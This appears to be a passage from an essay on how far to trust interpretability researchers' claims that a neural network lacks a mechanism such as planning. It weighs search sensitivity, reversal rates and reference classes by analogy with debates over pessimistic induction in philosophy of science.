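Ruhmkorff uses the urn to ask whether scientists have thought of the true theory at all, and notes that the urn fits science badly because nobody has a complete list of possible theories. Searches for mechanisms in neural networks have the same weakness. Researchers can test every layer and position, but they can't list every form a mechanism might take, so they may overestimate the share of possibilities they have ruled out.

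Researchers therefore have to measure sensitivity on known cases, and they usually have very few. Ma and Rui's patching found the line-break plan in Gemma 3 27B, where Maar and colleagues had also found one using a different intervention. That is one success in one attempt, and a method with a sensitivity of only 0.05 would do the same one time in 20. To be 95% confident that a method's sensitivity is at least 0.9, researchers would need 29 successes in 29 independent attempts. Even then, the method might do worse on a network that stores its plans differently.

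### Counting the search twice

The rate at which earlier claims failed can serve as $p$ if those claims rested on general arguments and the new case resembles them. Suppose that 40% of such claims turn out to be false. If a search with a sensitivity of 0.9 then finds no mechanism in a network covered by a new claim of this sort, the probability that the mechanism is absent rises from 60% to about 94%.

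Using the reversal rate of earlier claims as $p$ is a mistake if those claims also came from failed searches. In the group of 100 networks where half had the mechanism, the search found it 45 times and led to 55 negative claims, 5 of them false. The reversal rate is 9%, which is also the probability that a new claim from the same kind of search is false. That rate already accounts for the failed search, so entering it as $p$ and applying the formula again counts the failure twice and gives a probability of only 1%.

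The right value of $p$ in this example is 50%, the share of *all* the networks searched that had the mechanism. That includes the 45 where the search succeeded, which never led to a negative claim and so don't appear in a list of them. If we know the reversal rate $f$ and the sensitivity $s$ of the earlier searches, we can work backwards:

$$p = \frac{f}{f + (1-f)(1-s)}.$$

With $f = 1/11$ (the 9%) and $s = 0.9$, this gives 0.5 again. We can then use that value to judge a new search with a different sensitivity, as long as the new network resembles the old ones.

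The published rate at which these claims are overturned mixes claims from searches of very different quality with claims that rest on no search at all. Selective testing and reporting distort it further. No single correction accounts for all of this, so the raw rate is not a safe starting point for judging a new search.

### How much distrust?

The record could justify distrusting every claim that a network lacks a mechanism, or only claims made on certain grounds. It could also be so uninformative that we should ignore it and judge each claim by how well researchers searched for the mechanism.

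There is a good case for general distrust even without knowing what percentage of these claims have been overturned. Plausible arguments that a mechanism was absent have misled people about networks trained on board games, chess and rhyming poems, and these networks had very different designs and training. There is also reason to expect more such failures, because a claim about many networks is false if even one of them has the mechanism. Suppose someone denies a mechanism in 20 networks, and each independently has a 10% chance of containing it. The whole claim is true with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, even though the mechanism is rare. Networks in the same family resemble each other, so the real probability would usually be higher, but a claim about every network anyone will ever train covers far more than 20.

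The record is a strong reason to distrust broad negative claims. The risk comes from their breadth, so a claim that *every* language model plans carries the same risk. The record gives no reason to doubt a negative claim about one mechanism in one network, and several such claims have survived serious tests.

People who distrust only the claims made on certain bases can explain why those bases fail. Someone who reasons from the training objective never examines the network, and someone who judges from behavior will miss a mechanism too weak to decide the output, such as the planning features in the smaller Qwen-3 models. But a theorem holds for any network that meets its assumptions. These explanations apply to new cases even without a reliable count of overturned claims. Ruhmkorff makes the same point about the causes of error in medical research.

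This view's weakness is that it treats all failed searches alike. It counts a failed linear probe with one set of labels the same as a failed patching experiment whose method has found the same mechanism in 29 other networks, although the second is much better evidence. We could divide failed searches into narrower categories, but each would contain fewer cases, and eventually only one.

At that point the rates are useless, and the claim can only be judged by the quality of the search. Magnus and Callender defend a similar position about science. They distinguish wholesale arguments, which cover all successful theories at once, from retail arguments about one kind of thing, such as atoms. The physicists who discovered the W particle had to show that they weren't mistaking other events for it. They used independently tested theories to estimate how often such events occur, rather than asking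 how often earlier particle discoveries had been wrong. A researcher who measures how reliably a search finds known mechanisms is doing something similar for the claim that a mechanism is absent.

A good objection to ignoring the record comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which concludes that we should weigh both first-order evidence, which concerns a particular theory, and second-order evidence, which includes the track record of science and the reliability of its methods. A search's sensitivity is also a track record, though of a method rather than a type of claim. If nobody has searched, we can judge the claim only by the general argument for it, how broad that argument is, and what happened to similar arguments.

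The choice between these views matters less when the search is more sensitive. Suppose that before a search, one person's reference class suggests a 20% chance that the mechanism exists, and another person's suggests 60%. If a search with a sensitivity of 0.3 finds nothing, they put the probability of absence at 85% and 49%, so they still disagree about whether to believe the claim. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the figures are 98% and 87%, and both should believe that the mechanism is probably absent.
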